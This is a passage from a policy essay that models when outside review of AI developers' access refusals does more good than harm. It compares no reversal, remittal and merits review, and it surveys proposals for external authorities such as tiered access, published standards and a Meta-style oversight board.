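For example, if *k* is 1, the totals are 20 with no reversal, 15.6 with remittal and 14 with merits review. If *k* is 2, the totals are 20, 17.2 and 22, so merits review does more harm than no review.

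*k* is an average over the applicants whom the developer was right to refuse, most of whom are probably careless rather than criminal. If nine in ten would do no harm and the tenth would do 30 units of damage, *k* is 3. *k* would be lower for a reviewer that is good at spotting criminals but bad at spotting carelessness, because most of the people it wrongly let in would do no harm.

### Changing the rates

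The thresholds are very sensitive to the rates. If the merits reviewer wrongly reversed only four sound refusals instead of eight, the value of *k* up to which merits review beats remittal would rise from 1.25 to about 3.3. Correcting 17 wrongful refusals instead of 14 would raise it to only about 1.7. With these numbers, a review body should spend its money first on detecting bad applicants, and only then on correcting more wrongful refusals.

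The developer's accuracy matters even more. If the reviewer's error rates stay the same but only five of the 100 refusals are wrong, merits review corrects an average of 3.5 wrongful refusals and adds an average of 9.5 wrongful grants. Merits review is then the best option only if *k* is below about 0.26, and remittal is worthwhile only if *k* is below about 0.79. So if 95% of the developer's refusals are right, reviewing every refusal does more harm than good unless a wrongful refusal is more harmful than a wrongful grant.

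A general formula shows why. If a share *p* of refusals is wrong, and review reverses a fraction *a* of the wrongful ones and *b* of the sound ones, review is better than nothing when

*k* < *pa* / ((1 − *p*)*b*).

When *p* is small, even a low *b* applies to so many sound refusals that the new errors swamp the corrections.

The example assumes that everyone asks for review. In practice, people who know a decision is wrong have more reason to challenge it. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals can therefore correct mistakes using few resources. Litigants often know whether a court got their case wrong, so a higher court that hears only the cases they bring can concentrate on the likely errors.

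If all 20 wrongly refused applicants asked for review but only 20 of the other 80 did, the reviewer would correct 14 errors and add two. Merits review would then be best up to a *k* of 5, and remittal from 5 to 15. Shavell (2024) adds that an appeal is worth hearing only if its chance of success is above some threshold. A review body could apply this by having one reviewer spend an hour on each request and reject the hopeless ones.

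The argument is less convincing for access to hacking tools than for lawsuits. A criminal who has set up a fake security firm knows the refusal was right but will ask for review anyway. If the 20 rightly refused applicants who ask for review are the best liars, the reviewer might admit eight of them, and the advantage of fewer cases would disappear. A sensible filter would therefore require new evidence the reviewer can check, such as a letter from the pump manufacturer, and ignore how wronged the applicant sounds.

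Review may also change who applies. Schwartz criticised Shavell's 1995 model because it lets litigants choose whether to appeal but treats the cases that reach the trial court as fixed. If a second chance encourages weak firms to apply for access, the developer will correctly refuse more applications, and *p* will fall. A fee that successful applicants get back might discourage some of them, though a criminal gang could afford it more easily than a two-person testing firm.

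Review will also affect how the developer's staff make decisions. In the basic model in *Appeals Adjudicator Incentives* (2024), decision-makers who expect people to challenge bad decisions make good ones, so challenges are rare. When they can't predict who will appeal, some bad decisions still occur and the appeals cost money. But employees might take less care if they expect a reviewer to catch their mistakes. A developer could tell which effect was stronger by comparing the quality of its first decisions before and after it introduced review.

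### Proposals for an outside authority

Critics' proposals since Glasswing range from no power over refusals to full public control. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a small independent foundation, perhaps in Sweden, Switzerland or the Netherlands, with members from fields such as AI safety, public health and law. The foundation would ask named organisations who controls their AI systems and publish a judgement on whether the answers withstand scrutiny. It could embarrass a developer that had no answer but couldn't reverse any decision, and it would close after two years if no laboratory or fund took part. This corresponds to the "no reversal" row in the example above, although bad publicity might improve the developer's first decisions.

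RUSI wants developers and governments to agree on published standards for access. It accepts that this will take time and suggests starting with a few, such as what a "trusted" designation requires. It also asks what recourse there is for people placed "on the wrong side of the line", but doesn't propose a body to hear them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) similarly urges governments that restrict advanced models to publish their criteria and process. It also says developers should preserve access for allied countries' security agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders when they cut off everyone else. Kembery and colleagues suggested in 2024 that governments consider how to help people who lose access. A reviewer would first need a standard to apply, and these ideas would provide one.

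Another proposal prompted by Glasswing goes further. An external body would set the criteria for access, developers would have to justify their decisions against them, and an independent, democratically accountable regulator would oversee the results. The reasoning is that even a simple rule like "defenders first" requires someone to decide who counts as a defender, and a private company has no authority to decide this for other countries. The proposal doesn't specify whether the regulator could order a developer to admit an applicant, which would be merits review, or only demand a better justification, which would be closer to remittal.

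*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could use systems made for learning, even anonymously. Systems for research and development would have more checks as they became more capable, and only vetted organisations could use the most advanced ones. The public body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it is used in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four ratings would decide the tier, so a developer couldn't get a dangerous system into the lowest tier by calling it educational.

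Toh and Jain express the limit on access as *X* ≤ *B*, where *X* is how widely a system is available, from 0 for nobody to 1 for anyone who wants to download it, and *B* is the widest availability its ratings allow. The formula sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that refused everyone would satisfy it. Toh and Jain do want auditors to have access to the higher tiers, and they say that a system that meets its safety requirements should get the broadest access its tier permits. But they describe no appeal for an applicant who qualifies for a tier and is turned away. Their model would mainly prevent wrongful grants, and they admit that it concentrates the most capable systems in fewer hands.

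Moving the first decision to a public body doesn't remove the need for review. In June, US officials let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 (The News International, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*, 2026). A hospital omitted from their unexplained list was no better off than one Anthropic had refused.

The closest existing institution is the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes it as 20 experts from around the world who make binding decisions on individual pieces of content. Meta must also respond to the board's policy recommendations. So a private company can accept outsiders overruling its individual decisions. But Meta usually risks much less when the board wrongly restores a post than a developer does when it wrongly admits a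 hacker. *k* is low for most posts, and the calculation favours merits review when *k* is low.

### Where the case is strongest and weakest

Merits review is most useful when the dispute is about one applicant, the model is hosted, and the tier adds little to what the public can already do. The best candidates are existing users who lose access. A firm's year of clean logs is good evidence for the reviewer, so *b* should be low, and the developer can keep monitoring the account, which lowers *k*. The Daybreak users whose approvals disappeared through OpenAI's fault belong in this group. Since Daybreak Blue covers defensive work, wrongly restoring one user's access would probably do limited harm.

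Conflicts of interest strengthen the case. If a developer admits 30 security companies and refuses only the one that sells a scanner that competes with the developer's own, the refusal is more likely than usual to be wrong. In a merits review, the applicant can argue this without proving the harm to competition that antitrust law requires, and the reviewer could compare the applicant with the 30 companies the developer admitted.

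The contractor's application is less clear. The contractor wants to write working exploits and has no record with the developer, and its accounts could be used to do real damage if they were stolen. *k* might easily be 2 or 3. At the rates in the example, those values favour sending the refusal back with the evidence that the first employee missed.

Merits review is poorly suited to refusals for lack of capacity, because admitting one applicant may displace another. A reviewer could still check whether the shortage is real and whether the developer followed its announced rules in allocating places.

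The same caution applies to a refusal to open a programme to a whole industry. One mistaken order could admit 500 water companies, some with poor account security, and the reviewer would have to predict how all of them would behave. In such cases an outside reviewer can usefully ask for reasons and evidence, and send back a bad explanation.

The case for merits review is weakest when an applicant wants the developer to publish a model's weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, would allow this only when there is credible evidence that the risks are under control, because a mistake is permanent and users can strip out the safeguards. If *k* were 1,000, and a fifth of refusals were wrong as before, a reviewer that corrected 70% of them would do more good than harm only if it wrongly reversed fewer than about one in 5,700 of the sound refusals. No reviewer could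 show that it was this accurate, because no developer will ever refuse enough requests to test it. Similar reasoning applies to hosted models that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, because a single wrongful grant could do more harm than all the wrongful refusals together.
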